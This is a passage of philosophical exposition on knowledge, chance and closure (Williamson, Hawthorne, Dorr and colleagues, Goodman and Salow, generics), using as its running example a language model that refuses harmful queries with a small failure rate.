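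Ordinary talk about danger gives this some support. Suppose a child in a playground is safe from traffic, dogs and deep water, and there are no other hazards. It would be strange to say that she is still in danger, because there should then be something she is in danger from.

Someone might object that a person can cross a minefield in a thousand steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off a mine. The whole crossing is clearly dangerous, though no single step seems to be. A defender of Williamson's view can reply that if the crossing was dangerous, at least one of the steps was too, and presumably all of them were, since they carried the same risk. That seems reasonable for a minefield. The reply also shows that closure alone doesn't favour Felix, because if failures are close possibilities, neither he nor Ruth knows that the model will refuse.

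Williamson also offers an explanation of why people may wrongly deny that someone knows a long conjunction. In *Very Improbable Knowing* (2013), he argues that someone can know a proposition even though it is almost certain on her own evidence that she doesn't know it.

A dial can illustrate his simplest model. The pointer is at the left, in the middle or at the right, and the person reading it can't tell neighbouring positions apart. When the pointer is at the left, she knows that it isn't at the right. But for all she knows, it is in the middle, where she couldn't rule out the right. If she initially treats the positions as equally likely, the probability on her evidence that she knows the pointer isn't at the right is therefore only one half. The middle could instead be divided into 99 positions that she can't distinguish from one another or from either end. If she initially treats all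 101 positions as equally likely, then when the pointer is at the left she still knows that it isn't at the right, but the probability on her evidence that she knows this is only one in a hundred.

Something similar might be true of Felix. Suppose he knows, of each query in the original queue, that the model will refuse it. On his evidence, the probability that he knows this is 99.9% for each query, independently of the others. Then, on Williamson's view, he also knows that the model will refuse all thousand, but the probability on his evidence that he knows this is 37%. For ten thousand queries, the probability is about one in 22,000. Anyone who judged that case by his evidence would conclude that he almost certainly doesn't know, and might take this for a counterexample to closure. Williamson thinks that some apparent counterexamples come from neglecting the possibility that someone knows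 something even though it is improbable on their evidence that they know it. The historian might likewise know that her book has no errors without being entitled to claim that she knows.

This is a good explanation of why Felix should be reluctant to *say* that he knows, but it is less clear what use his knowledge would be to him. The earlier discussion of evidence and credence suggested that Ruth could know that the model will refuse while having a credence of only 0.999. The gap between 0.999 and certainty is small enough to ignore in most situations. If Felix knows that the model will refuse all ten thousand queries, and his credence follows the chance, he should be almost certain that what he knows is false. If his knowledge fixes his credence instead, he should bet everything he owns on an outcome that has one chance in 22,000. Both results are much harder to accept than the loss of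 closure for long lists.

The view also depends on an account of closeness, since Williamson has rejected the idea that a high chance makes an outcome close. According to 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, a summary of Hawthorne's views on a philosophy website, Hawthorne worries that if safety theorists say almost nothing about closeness, their theory describes the structure of knowledge and little more. The theory implies that if Felix knows about each query, he can come to know about all of them by deduction, but it doesn't help him or Ruth determine whether failure is a close possibility.

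### How small the quantum risks are

One can also defend closure by accepting that risks add up but denying that the total is large. Douven and Uffink (2012), in *Quantum probabilities and the conjunction principle*, argue that the sceptical threat from quantum mechanics is illusory given how small the relevant probabilities are.

Suppose that a marble has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of tunnelling through a floor, which is a large overestimate. If eight billion people each dropped one marble every second for a century, they would drop about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ marbles. The chance that any of them would tunnel is at most about one in 40 billion. It would take about 7 × 10²⁹ marbles to make tunnelling more likely than not. Nobody could form that many beliefs about marbles, let alone deduce their conjunction. So if quantum events were the only source of risk, the conjunction of everything a person actually knows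 about the future could have a chance extremely close to 1.

This is reassuring about ordinary knowledge, but it doesn't fully answer Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio. Their argument requires only that the laws of nature allow a case with enough people and marbles, and multi-premise closure is meant to hold for any possible reasoner. A defender of closure could restrict the principle to conclusions with a high chance of being true. This would remove the conflict with Low Chance, but the principle would no longer guarantee that deduction from known premises produces knowledge.

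The tiny size of quantum probabilities doesn't help Felix, because his model fails with a probability of one in a thousand, so even his original queue will probably contain a failure. If the probability were 10⁻³⁰, the chance of any failure in a million queries would be at most 10⁻²⁴, and he could safely ignore it. Many everyday risks are also far larger than quantum ones. For example, someone who parks her car on a street can't use physics to show that the chance of theft is negligible over thousands of nights.

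### A million deductions

*Single-premise closure* is multi-premise closure restricted to one premise. If someone knows a premise, and comes to believe a conclusion solely by competently deducing it from that premise while still knowing the premise, then she knows the conclusion. This looks less risky than multi-premise closure, because a conclusion that follows from a single premise is at least as probable as the premise. For example, if the model refuses all thousand queries, it must refuse the seventeenth, so the seventeenth refusal is at least as probable as all thousand together. Giving up multi-premise closure might therefore seem to confine the problem to reasoning from several premises.

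Lasonen-Aarnio argues that single-premise closure faces the same problem, because people can make mistakes when they reason. She and Hawthorne illustrate this in their joint paper with a long chain of deductions. Suzy starts with something she knows and deduces a conclusion from it, then deduces another conclusion from that one, and so on for a million steps. At each step there is a one-in-a-million chance that a random event in her brain will make her infer a falsehood without noticing. The chance that she goes wrong somewhere is:

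1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

With five million steps, the chance of error would be over 99%. Suppose Suzy is lucky and makes no mistakes, but the high chance of error still prevents her from knowing the last conclusion. Then at some step she must have known the premise and competently deduced the conclusion without coming to know it, so single-premise closure would be false.

Lasonen-Aarnio also gives a case with only one deductive step, assuming the view that a belief must be true in at least 90% of close worlds. A person who is about 175.9 cm tall believes that she will be the same height in a week, although she has taken a hormone that has a 10% chance of making her grow by at least a centimetre. Her belief is therefore true in 90% of close worlds. She deduces that her height will be between 175 and 176 cm, but she had an independent 10% chance of picking the wrong interval. The premise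 is true and the deduction correct in only 81% of close worlds. In at least 18% she ends up with a false belief about her height, so the conclusion fails the 90% requirement even though the premise meets it.

Lasonen-Aarnio objects to trying to avoid the problem by restricting the principle to people who can't make mistakes in reasoning, because a closure principle is meant to describe how real people gain knowledge by deduction. A theory of perception that applied only to people with infallible eyesight would have the same flaw.

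*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* offers a more promising reply, which separates two risks. One is that Suzy will reason badly and arrive at some other conclusion. The other is that the conclusion she actually reaches is false. If that conclusion follows from the premise, this second risk is no greater than the risk that the premise is false. Martin Smith had already drawn a similar distinction and argued that only the risk that the conclusion is false matters.

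The paper supports this with the case of Beth, an excellent logician whose rival had a chip put in her brain while she slept. Whenever she starts a deduction, the chip has a 90% chance of activating and spoiling her reasoning. One morning it doesn't activate, and she competently deduces a conclusion from something she knows. It seems that she knows the conclusion, even though she was very likely to get it wrong. She was lucky to reason well, but given that she did, it was no accident that her conclusion was true. Similarly, an employee who overhears that his boss will fire him may have been very unlikely to hear it, but he still knows it.

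The disagreement is about whether false beliefs in *other* conclusions should count against the belief someone actually formed. In the height example, Lasonen-Aarnio counts them because the person could easily have chosen the wrong interval by the same process. According to the defence, they are irrelevant.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio raise another puzzle about Suzy's chain. John, an onlooker who knows her error rate but can't follow her reasoning, overhears her final conclusion and believes it. He doesn't seem to know it, since from his point of view she probably made a mistake somewhere. But his belief is true in exactly the same close worlds as hers, so safety can't explain why she would know and he wouldn't. If she *told* him the conclusion, a natural principle about testimony would imply that he did know it.

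They also caution against concluding too quickly that Suzy lacks knowledge, because which possibilities count as close can change over time. Suppose there was a high chance yesterday that someone would drug a woman today and make her hallucinate a tree, but the would-be poisoner has since died. Yesterday's high chance doesn't stop her from knowing that she sees a real tree. Similarly, a high chance of error at the start of Suzy's chain doesn't show that error was still a close possibility when she reached the end.

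The reply in defence of single-premise closure therefore looks fairly strong, but it doesn't help Felix. Suzy's last conclusion follows from one thing she knew at the start, so its chance of being true was at least as high. Felix's conclusion is less probable than any of his premises, even if he deduces it without mistakes.

### "It will refuse all million queries"

Suppose that Felix now has a better model, which fails independently on one query in 100,000, and a queue of a million queries. He believes of each query that the model will refuse it, and deduces that it will refuse them all. The chance of this is again about one in 22,000. If the model fails even once, his conclusion is false, and on every view he doesn't know it. The views differ over what he knew if, against the odds, the model does refuse them all:

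| View | Does he know it of each query? | Does he know it of all million? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge allows no chance of error | No | No |
| One person's total risk of error must stay low | Only of some | No |
| A belief may be false in a few close worlds | Yes | No |
| Closeness depends on the believer | Only of some, at most | No |
| Closeness depends on the belief | Yes | No |
| Safety is not a matter of probability | Yes, if no failure is close | Yes, if no failure is close |

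A "yes" in the table assumes that Felix meets any other requirements for knowledge, such as Smith's condition on justification. Only the last view, Williamson's, allows him to know that the model will refuse all million queries. But if the random draw makes failure a close possibility, as it may in Ruth's case, he doesn't know this even on Williamson's view, and he doesn't know about the individual queries either.

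Williamson's view also wouldn't give Felix a reason to make the claim before the model has answered. If he made the same claim about 22,000 such queues, he should expect to be right about only one of them, and he couldn't tell which. Judging closeness separately for each belief fits his situation better, because it lets him rely on the model for any one query without committing to a claim that is almost certainly false.

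The conflict disappears if the model is reliable enough for the length of the queue. Felix earlier needed a rate of one failure in 100 million queries to be 99% confident of a million refusals. At that rate, Low Chance doesn't prevent him from knowing that the model will refuse all million. With a billion queries, the chance that it refuses them all falls to one in 22,000 again.

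## Knowledge about sequences of chance events

The chance that the model in the running example will refuse a million queries in a row is less than one in 10⁴³⁴, so nobody should predict that it will. If people can know anything about what such a model will do, they can apparently know that it will fail at least once in those million queries. But this raises a puzzle about by what point they can know it will have failed. Dorr and colleagues set out this puzzle in 2014 using a row of coins.

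### A thousand coins

A thousand fair coins lie in a row. A man flips them in order and stops when one lands heads or he runs out of coins. An observer knows these rules and everything else she is in a position to know about the outcome. In fact the second coin will land heads, so he will never flip the other 998.

Before he starts, she seems to know that he won't reach coin 1,000, because he would first have to flip 999 tails in a row. The chance of that is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. But a principle that Dorr and colleagues call Fair Coins is also compelling. If someone knows that a coin is fair, and for all she knows somebody will flip it, then for all she knows it will land tails.

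These two thoughts conflict. Dorr and colleagues show this with four claims that can't all be true:

1. She knows that he won't reach coin 1,000.
2. For each coin after the first, if she knows that he won't reach it, she knows that the coin before it won't land tails.
3. For each coin, if she knows that it won't land tails, she knows that he won't reach it.
4. She doesn't know that he won't reach coin 1.

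By claims 1 and 2, she knows that coin 999 won't land tails, since tails would take him on to coin 1,000. By claim 3, she therefore knows that he won't reach coin 999. The same two steps show that she knows he won't reach coin 998, and so on down to coin 1, which contradicts claim 4.

Claim 4 is obviously true, because he is about to flip coin 1. Claim 2 is hard to deny, because she knows the rules. That leaves claim 1 or claim 3 to reject, and claim 3 is Fair Coins applied to this row. Dorr and colleagues keep claim 1 and give up Fair Coins. If she knows that he won't reach coin 1,000 but doesn't know this about coin 1, there must be a first coin that she knows he won't reach. She knows that the coin just before it is fair, and for all she knows he will flip it, yet she knows that it won't land tails.

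"Know" is vague, so there may be no coin that is definitely the first. This doesn't obviously save Fair Coins. Rothschild and Spectre point out that on one standard theory of vagueness, a general claim is false if it is false on every way of making the vague word precise. On every precise threshold for knowledge, some coin is the first, so claim 3 is false.

The coins needn't be fair either. However strongly they favour tails, a long enough row will contain a coin that she knows he won't reach. By the same argument, there is then a coin that she knows won't land tails, even though for all she knows he will flip it, and it would almost certainly land tails if he did.

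### The falling leaf

The easiest response is to deny that she knows he won't reach coin 1,000. People often deny that the owner of a lottery ticket knows it will lose, and the coin case seems similar. In *One or Two Puzzles about Knowledge, Probability and Conditionals*, Schulz (2021) also finds it relatively doubtful that anyone can know from probabilities alone that a sequence of tosses wasn't all heads.

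Dorr and colleagues reply that this denial would extend to ordinary knowledge of the future. They return to the maple leaf that seems certain to be gone by February. Suppose that whenever the leaf is still on the tree, it has a 99.5% chance of staying there for another hour. If someone knows in October that it will be gone by February, there must be a first hour by the end of which she knows it will be gone. For all she knows, the leaf will still be there when that hour begins, and it would then very probably last the hour. This case has the same structure as the puzzle about biased coins, so anyone who solves that puzzle by denying claim 1 should apparently also deny that she knows the leaf will fall by February.

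Rothschild and Spectre doubt that much of our knowledge of the future depends on processes like this. They call the leaf example highly unrealistic and suggest radioactive decay as a closer parallel. But even if decay is the only real case, Fair Coins might still have the unwelcome implication that nobody can know that a collection of unstable particles will decay within any finite time.

Some philosophers already accept that people know little about the future, but think that many beliefs about it are *justified*. They face a similar puzzle, because the four claims are still inconsistent when "knows" is replaced throughout with "has justification to believe". In *Coin trials*, Smith keeps the justification version of Fair Coins and argues that it doesn't inevitably lead to scepticism about the future. He thinks the claim's conflict with a widespread theory of justification may be a reason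 to doubt that theory. This fits his normic account, on which a fair coin that lands tails needs no more explanation than one that lands heads, while a leaf that stayed on its tree all winter would presumably need more explanation than one that fell.

### Where the threshold falls

Rothschild and Spectre have an explanation of how Fair Coins can fail that doesn't depend on a dislike of scepticism. It uses the threshold view, on which knowing something requires a rational credence in it of at least some fixed value. The man reaches coin *n* only if the previous *n* − 1 coins all land tails, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. At a threshold of 99%, these are the important coins:

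| Coin | Probability that he doesn't reach it | Probability that it doesn't land tails |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 7 | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 99.2% | 99.6% |

Coin 8 is the first coin she can know he won't reach. Coin 7 is the counterexample to Fair Coins. The probability that he won't reach it is 98.4%, which is below 99%, but the probability that it won't land tails is 99.2%. The second probability is higher because it also includes the 0.8% chance that he reaches coin 7 and it lands heads.

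This also helps explain why Fair Coins sounds right. Saying that a coin won't land tails normally implies that it will land heads, which nobody can know about a fair coin. Here it means only that at least one of the first seven coins will land heads.

The same calculation applies to the model. Suppose a tester sends it queries one at a time and stops at the first failure. The model fails on each query with probability 0.001, so the probability of a failure by query *n* is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 98.9991% for n = 4,602 and 99.0001% for n = 4,603. Although each query is unlikely to fail, the claim "a failure will have occurred by query 4,603" therefore meets a 99% threshold. The same claim about query 4,602 falls just below it.

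Query 4,603 corresponds to coin 7. If the tester knows that the model will fail on or before that query, she knows that it won't refuse query 4,603, because either she will have stopped already or the model will fail on it. But for all she knows, she will send that query, and the model would then have a 99.9% chance of refusing it.

This knowledge is fragile. If she reaches query 4,603, she should abandon her prediction rather than conclude that the model is about to fail. Rothschild and Spectre compare it to what Hawthorne calls "junk" knowledge, which is knowledge of an "either A or B" claim that rests almost entirely on A. Someone who learns that A is false should give up the whole claim instead of inferring B.

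A related puzzle is harder to explain. "Either the model will fail within 4,602 queries or it will fail on query 4,603" seems to imply "If it doesn't fail within 4,602 queries, it will fail on query 4,603". A tester who knows the first statement therefore seems able to deduce the second, even though a model that hasn't failed within 4,602 queries has only a 0.1% chance of failing on the next. In *A puzzle about knowing conditionals*, Rothschild and Spectre suggest a very strong restriction on inferring a conditional from an either-or statement. They grant that the threshold view alone doesn't solve this puzzle.

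The threshold explanation also conflicts with multi-premise closure. "Coin 7 will land tails or he won't reach it" and "coin 7 won't land tails" each have a probability of 99.2%. Together they imply that he won't reach coin 7, which has a probability of only 98.4%. If the observer could know both premises, she would still be unable to know what follows from them.

### Which principles survive

Giving up Fair Coins means giving up any general principle that implies it. Dorr and colleagues compare several principles about a chance that is large enough to be "substantial":

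| Principle | For all she knows, P, if … | Compatible with claim 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual Unlikelihood | there is a substantial chance that P | Yes |
| Actual Future Unlikelihood | there is or will be a substantial chance that P | Yes |
| Possible Future Unlikelihood | *for all she knows*, there is or will be a substantial chance that P | No |
| Known Conditional Unlikelihood | she knows that P has a substantial chance given Q, and for all she knows, Q | No |

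Possible Future Unlikelihood implies Fair Coins in one step. For all the observer knows, he will reach coin 7, and the chance of tails will then be 50%, so by the principle, for all she knows, coin 7 will land tails. For the model, the principle implies that nobody can know there will be a failure even in a million queries. It also makes the leaf example harder to dismiss as unrealistic, since it applies to anyone who can't rule out that leaves fall in this way.

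Actual Future Unlikelihood depends on the actual present and future chances. The chance that coin 7 lands tails is 0.8% at the start. It rises to 1.6% after the first coin lands tails, and drops to zero when the second lands heads. If 1.6% isn't substantial, the principle allows the observer to know that coin 7 won't land tails.

Known Conditional Unlikelihood has a simpler counterexample. Jack knows tens of thousands of people, and lightning will strike one of them, Jill, next week. Unless scepticism is true, Jack can know that it won't strike him. "Lightning will strike Jack or Jill" is true, so it is true for all he knows. Given this, there is about an even chance that lightning will strike Jack. The principle therefore wrongly implies that, for all he knows, lightning will strike him.

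### True, very likely and still not known

Dorr and colleagues argue that, for the observer to know the man won't flip a thousand tails, it isn't enough that this is true and that she knows it is very likely.

Suppose the first 999 coins all land tails and coin 1,000 lands heads. "Coin 1,000 won't land tails" is then true, and its chance at the start was as close to 1 as before. If truth and a known high chance were enough for knowledge, she would know in advance that this coin, which he will in fact flip, won't land tails. Dorr and colleagues find that implausible. They support this judgment with a margin for error. If a possible sequence of results differs from the actual one in only one place, then for all she knows that sequence will occur. A sequence of a thousand tails differs from the actual sequence only in the last place.

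The margin also rules out a more cautious proposal, that she can know a *remarkable* outcome won't happen as long as the actual outcome is unremarkable. There must be some shortest run of tails that would be remarkable. If the actual sequence is one tail short of that run and ends with a head instead, it is unremarkable, so the proposal implies that she knew the remarkable run wouldn't happen. But the two sequences differ in only one place, which is too close for her to have known this.

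Suppose the tester predicts that the model will fail by query 20,000. The chance that she is wrong is about two in a billion. The model then refuses 19,999 queries and fails on the last. Her prediction was true, and it was almost certain to be true when she made it. But just before the last query it had a 99.9% chance of being false, so by Actual Future Unlikelihood she didn't know it.

### Learning that a coin is unfair

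People who deny that anyone knows what will happen often add that we can still know the chances. Dorr and colleagues argue that Possible Future Unlikelihood threatens this knowledge too.

Suppose someone flips a double-headed coin repeatedly, sees only heads, and eventually concludes that it isn't fair. If she can learn this, there is a first flip after which she is in a position to know it. Just before that flip, the coin was fair for all she knew. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so by Possible Future Unlikelihood, the coin was *fair and about to land heads* for all she knew. She then saw it land heads and inferred that it wasn't fair.

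This is odd, because she would have seen the same thing in the case she couldn't rule out. Dorr and colleagues express this as a principle, Inferential Anti-Dogmatism: if, for all someone knows, P is true and Q is false, she can't come to know Q just by learning P and inferring Q from it and what she already knew. Given this principle, anyone who accepts Possible Future Unlikelihood seems unable to learn that the coin is unfair.

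Dorr and colleagues don't rely heavily on this argument, because many sceptics about the future already have reason to reject the anti-dogmatism principle. For example, a digital thermometer reads 45 degrees, and its owner concludes that the temperature is between 40 and 50. Before she looked, there was a tiny chance that the temperature would jump to 55 while a fault kept the reading at 45. Sceptics who think that no such chance can be ruled out in advance, but that the owner still learns the temperature from the reading, must already reject the principle.

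Goodman later rejected it himself. In *Epistemology Normalized* (2022), he and Bernhard Salow argue that people can gain knowledge by being told something they already knew. Suppose that a man flips a fair coin until it lands heads, which happens on the first flip. An observer who hasn't seen the result knows, at a threshold of 99%, that he needed at most seven flips. A reliable witness then tells her this. With longer runs excluded, the probability that he needed all seven is 1/127, or 0.8%, so she can now know that he needed at most six. Before that, she couldn't have ruled out exactly seven flips without relying on a claim below the threshold.

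If Goodman and Salow are right, Dorr and colleagues' argument about knowledge of chances loses one of its premises, but the argument that Possible Future Unlikelihood leads to scepticism about the future is unaffected.

### Knowing that one knows

The *KK principle* holds that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. *Taking a chance on KK* (Goodman and Salow 2017) draws a new argument against this principle from Dorr and colleagues' discussion of the coins.

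The argument starts from Weak Fair Coins, a consequence of Actual Future Unlikelihood. According to this principle, if a coin is fair and somebody *will* flip it, then for all anyone knows it will land tails. Suppose the observer knows this principle and also knows that coin 7 won't land tails. By KK, she can know that she knows this. She can then reason that if he were going to flip coin 7, she wouldn't know that it won't land tails. Since she does know this, she can conclude that he won't flip it, which she wasn't in a position to know.

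Dorr and colleagues resolve the conflict by rejecting KK. They compare the case to seeing a barn in an area that may contain convincing fakes. Perhaps someone can know that she is looking at a barn only if there are no fakes nearby, but it is much less plausible that she must also be able to know that there are none. Similarly, the observer's knowledge may depend on the chances staying low even if she cannot know that they will.

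Goodman and Salow look for a way to keep KK without becoming sceptics. One option is to replace Actual Future Unlikelihood with the weaker Actual Unlikelihood, which concerns only present chances. The observer can then know at the start that coin 1,000 won't land tails, even in the rare case where it will be flipped. If she watches 999 tails, she loses that knowledge along the way, as the chance that coin 1,000 will land tails rises to 50%.

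This works less well if she doesn't watch. Suppose that he flips one coin a minute, the first lands heads, which ends the experiment, and nobody tells her. She knows that coin 7 won't land tails, but not that he won't reach it. She gets no further evidence, so her knowledge of the outcome shouldn't change. But when the time for the seventh flip comes, she can reason that if he were about to flip coin 7, there would be a 50% chance of tails and she wouldn't know that it won't land tails. By KK, she knows that she does know that it won't land tails, so she can conclude, just by waiting, that he isn't about to flip it. Goodman and Salow call this "seeming clairvoyance" and conclude that a defender of KK must give up Actual Unlikelihood as well.

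The remaining option is Known Unlikelihood, under which a substantial chance of error rules out knowledge only if the person knows about it. This avoids the clairvoyance, but it is unclear why a high chance of being wrong should prevent knowledge only once the person finds out about it.

It is also unclear how much the observer loses if KK is false. Salow argues in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* that someone can go from merely knowing something to knowing that she knows it, and so on without limit, without her knowledge improving in any way.

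### Normality built from probability

Goodman and Salow appeal to *normality* to explain how learning about chances can destroy knowledge. People may assume that things are fairly normal, given their evidence, so they may ignore possibilities that are much less normal than others. But evidence that rules out the most normal possibilities can make the remaining ones worth taking seriously.

*Knowledge from Probability* (2021) defines normality in terms of probability, relative to a question. To find out what someone may believe, we rank the possible answers to the question by probability. Starting with the most probable, we include answers until their total probability reaches the threshold, along with any others tied with the last one. The person may believe that the true answer is one of these.

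Suppose a single coin is flipped until it lands heads. At a threshold of 99%, an observer may believe at the start that the first heads will come by the seventh flip. If the first flip lands tails, she may believe only that heads will come by the eighth. Similarly, the tester may believe at the start that the model's first failure will come by query 4,603. After a thousand refusals, she may believe only that it will come by query 5,603.

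How much of this the observer knows depends on whether KK holds. Suppose the coin will first land heads on the second flip. On the version of the theory that keeps KK, she knows at the start that heads will come within seven flips, but loses this knowledge when she sees the first flip land tails. On a version with a margin for error, she knows at the start only that heads will come within eight flips. She loses no knowledge when the first flip lands tails, but KK fails.

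Knowledge depends on the question because normality does. Goodman and Salow imagine ten people who each flip a coin until it lands heads. At a threshold of 95%, someone who asks how many rounds the whole experiment will last may believe it will last between two and eight, while someone who asks for the exact outcome of every coin may believe only that it won't last more than nineteen.

This offers a different answer to Felix's argument about his thousand queries. If Ruth asks whether the model will refuse the next query, the probability that it will is 99.9%, so at a threshold of 99% she can know that it will. Felix can know the same about each of his queries when he considers it alone. But if he asks what the model will do with all thousand, the outcomes needed to reach 99% probability include cases with up to four failures, and any query might be among the failures. He can then believe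 that there will be at most four failures, but he can't believe of any particular query that the model will refuse it. He can combine what he knows relative to any single question, but there is no single question relative to which he knows that the model will refuse each of the thousand.

The account has a gap because Goodman and Salow don't say what determines the question. If the question is just whether something is true, a true answer with a high enough probability counts as knowledge. They acknowledge that this is open to the usual objections about beliefs that are true by luck. One could reply that no context supplies such a simple question, but then Ruth would need another way to know that the model will refuse her query.

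*Epistemology Normalized* considers an alternative that treats different subjects as separate dimensions of normality. A faulty thermometer then doesn't stop someone from learning her weight from a working scale, and no change of question is needed. But with enough dimensions, she can know a conjunction that is very improbable on her evidence, the same result that made Williamson's view of Felix hard to accept. Goodman and Salow don't choose between the two approaches.

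They do reject Smith's idea that heads and tails are always equally normal. On their view, each extra tails makes a sequence slightly less normal, and these small differences add up. Otherwise, nobody could learn that a coin is double-headed by watching it land heads a hundred times. They take Smith to accept a similar consequence when he denies that the same person winning a lottery fifty years in a row would justify believing that someone had rigged it. They find this unacceptably sceptical, since scientists learn about laws of nature in much the same way.

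More recently, Goodman and Salow, in *Belief revision normalized*, have applied the theory to changes of belief. Someone draws balls, with replacement, from a bag that contains either five red balls and five black, or six red and four black. After enough draws, one more red ball entitles her to believe that the bag favours red. She shouldn't be surprised if the next ball is black, but if it is, she should give up that belief. A red ball multiplies the odds that the bag favours red by 1.2 and a black one multiplies them by 0.8, so the two together lower the odds slightly. This conflicts with the standard theory of belief revision, on which evidence compatible with a person's beliefs should never make her give any of them up.

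## Claims about chances and frequencies instead of outcomes

If Felix sends the original model a million queries, he can't know that it will refuse them all, because it almost certainly won't. But he may know something weaker. Here are five statements that he or Ruth could make about those queries:

| Statement | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| "It will refuse this query." | The model refuses this query | It gives a forbidden answer to this query |
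| "It will refuse all of them." | The model refuses a million times | It gives even one forbidden answer |
| "About one in a thousand will fail." | The number of failures is near 1,000 | The number is far from 1,000, or zero |
| "Each has a 0.1% chance of failing." | The model, its settings and each query produce that probability | The probability is different for some query |
| "The model refuses such requests." | Refusing is what the model generally does, or is meant to do | It has no such tendency, or no such rule applies |

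If the model fails on 1,020 of a million queries, it hasn't refused them all, but the frequency claim that about one in a thousand will fail is true. If it refused all million, the frequency claim would be false. The claim that each query has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure could still be true, though nobody should keep believing it after such an improbable run. The patchy model always answers one particular query in every thousand and refuses the rest, so the frequency claim is true of it, but the chance claim is false because each query's chance of failure is either 0 or 1.

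### "The model refuses such requests"

Linguists call a sentence like "Mary smokes after work" a *habitual*, which is a general statement about one individual. Habituals resemble *generics*, which are general statements about kinds, such as "tigers are striped". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains that generics tolerate exceptions, such as an albino tiger, and don't specify how many members of the kind have the property. "Books are paperbacks" is false although over 80% of books are, while "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do.

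Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, compares the two families of theories about generics. In one, a generic is true if enough instances fit it; in the other, it states a rule. Suppose a supermarket manager raises the price of bananas from $0.49 to $1 a pound, but incompetent cashiers keep charging the old price. "Bananas sell for $1 a pound" then seems true as a statement of the rule but false as a description of what happens. Similarly, a developer may say "The model refuses such requests" because refusal is the company's policy, while a customer takes this as a report of the model's behaviour. Read as a statement of policy, the sentence could be true even if the model usually complied with them.

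On Cohen's own account of the descriptive reading, an ordinary generic requires a probability above one half, and the generalisation must also hold in every part of the group that people naturally pick out. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests overall but answers most of those for copyrighted text. "It usually refuses harmful requests" is then true, but on Cohen's account "It refuses harmful requests" isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports experimental evidence against the second requirement, because adults readily accept generics about a property found in only one such part of a kind. Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, also analyses generics in terms of conditional probabilities.

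Some generics make a comparison instead. Cohen suggests that "Frenchmen eat horsemeat" is true if a Frenchman is more likely to eat it than a person of arbitrary nationality, even if both are unlikely to. So "this model gives out poison recipes" might be true of a model that does so once in a thousand requests, if other models do so less often. "This model refuses requests for poison recipes" could also be true of the same model.

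A generic can still support a reasonable guess. If dogs have four legs and Fido is a dog, it is reasonable to conclude that Fido has four legs, until we learn that he lost one. Ruth can likewise expect a refusal until she learns, say, that the query uses a wording known to get past the model's refusals. But the generic gives Felix no reason to expect a run without exceptions, and he can't infer from it how many exceptions to expect.

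### Predicting the number of failures

For *n* independent queries that each fail with probability *p*, the expected number of failures is np. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from this, is √(np(1 − p)). For a million queries at p = 0.001, these are 1,000 and about 32. A result below 800 or above 1,200 would be more than six standard deviations out, and its probability is less than one in a billion. The number of queries has opposite effects on this kind of prediction and on Felix's original claim:

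| Queries | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of a number within 20% of expected | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 57% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 96% | less than 10⁻⁴³ |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | over 99.9999999% | less than 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

The *law of large numbers* is the general fact behind the fourth column. As the number of independent queries grows, the probability that the observed failure rate differs from *p* by more than any fixed margin approaches zero. Chebyshev's inequality gives a simple proof. For any margin ε:

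P(observed rate differs from p by at least ε) ≤ p(1 − p) / (nε²)

The right-hand side shrinks as *n* grows. For a million queries and a margin of 0.0002, which is 200 failures, the bound is 2.5%. The true probability is much smaller than this.

The law of large numbers applies to the rate of failures, not the number. If each query independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the standard deviation rises to about 1,000 failures over a billion queries, but that is only 0.1% of the million expected. The prediction also has to give a range, because the chance of exactly 1,000 failures in a million queries is only about 1.3%. A range of 938 to 1,062 would be right about 95% of the time.

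So Felix can apparently know that between 800 and 1,200 queries will fail, and therefore that the model won't refuse them all. By Dorr and colleagues' principle about later chances, he doesn't know this if the run comes so close to either limit that the chance of error becomes substantial at some point.

A shared cause can make the prediction false without changing any single query's risk. Suppose that each morning a fair coin toss decides which of two settings the model uses all day, one with a failure rate of 0.05% and the other 0.15%. Before the toss, every query has a 0.1% chance of failing, and the expected number of failures in a million queries that day is still 1,000. But the actual number will be around 500 or 1,500, so the prediction of "between 800 and 1,200" is almost certainly false.

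If any two results have the same correlation *ρ*, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is:

variance = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In the example *ρ* is only 0.00025, far too small to notice in a few queries, but it multiplies the variance by about 251 and raises the standard deviation from 32 to 500. More queries on the same day don't help, because they all share one coin toss. Each new day has its own toss, so over many days the failure rate settles near 0.1% again. Even a thousand days aren't enough for the rate to settle in the case of the rare faulty update, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching off refusals on any given day, because there is a 37% chance that none of those days is a bad one.

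### Credences as knowledge

For a single query, Ruth can instead claim that the chance of refusal is 99.9%. If she has good evidence for that figure, she can have ordinary knowledge of this fact about the model. But the claim is no longer true once the model has answered. Until she reads the answer, it still seems right for her to say "It probably refused", and it seems she could know this.

Sarah Moss (2018) argues that a credence, such as a credence of 0.4 that it is raining, can be knowledge in the same way as a full belief. As MacFarlane explains in *On Probabilistic Knowledge* (2019), to believe that snow is likely, in Moss's sense, is just to have a high credence in snow, not to believe anything about chances, past frequencies or evidence. Moss represents the content of such a belief as a set of probability spaces, each made up of some possible worlds and a way of assigning probabilities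 to them. "It probably refused" corresponds to the set of spaces in which refusal has a probability above one half. Ruth believes it if her own credences belong to that set.

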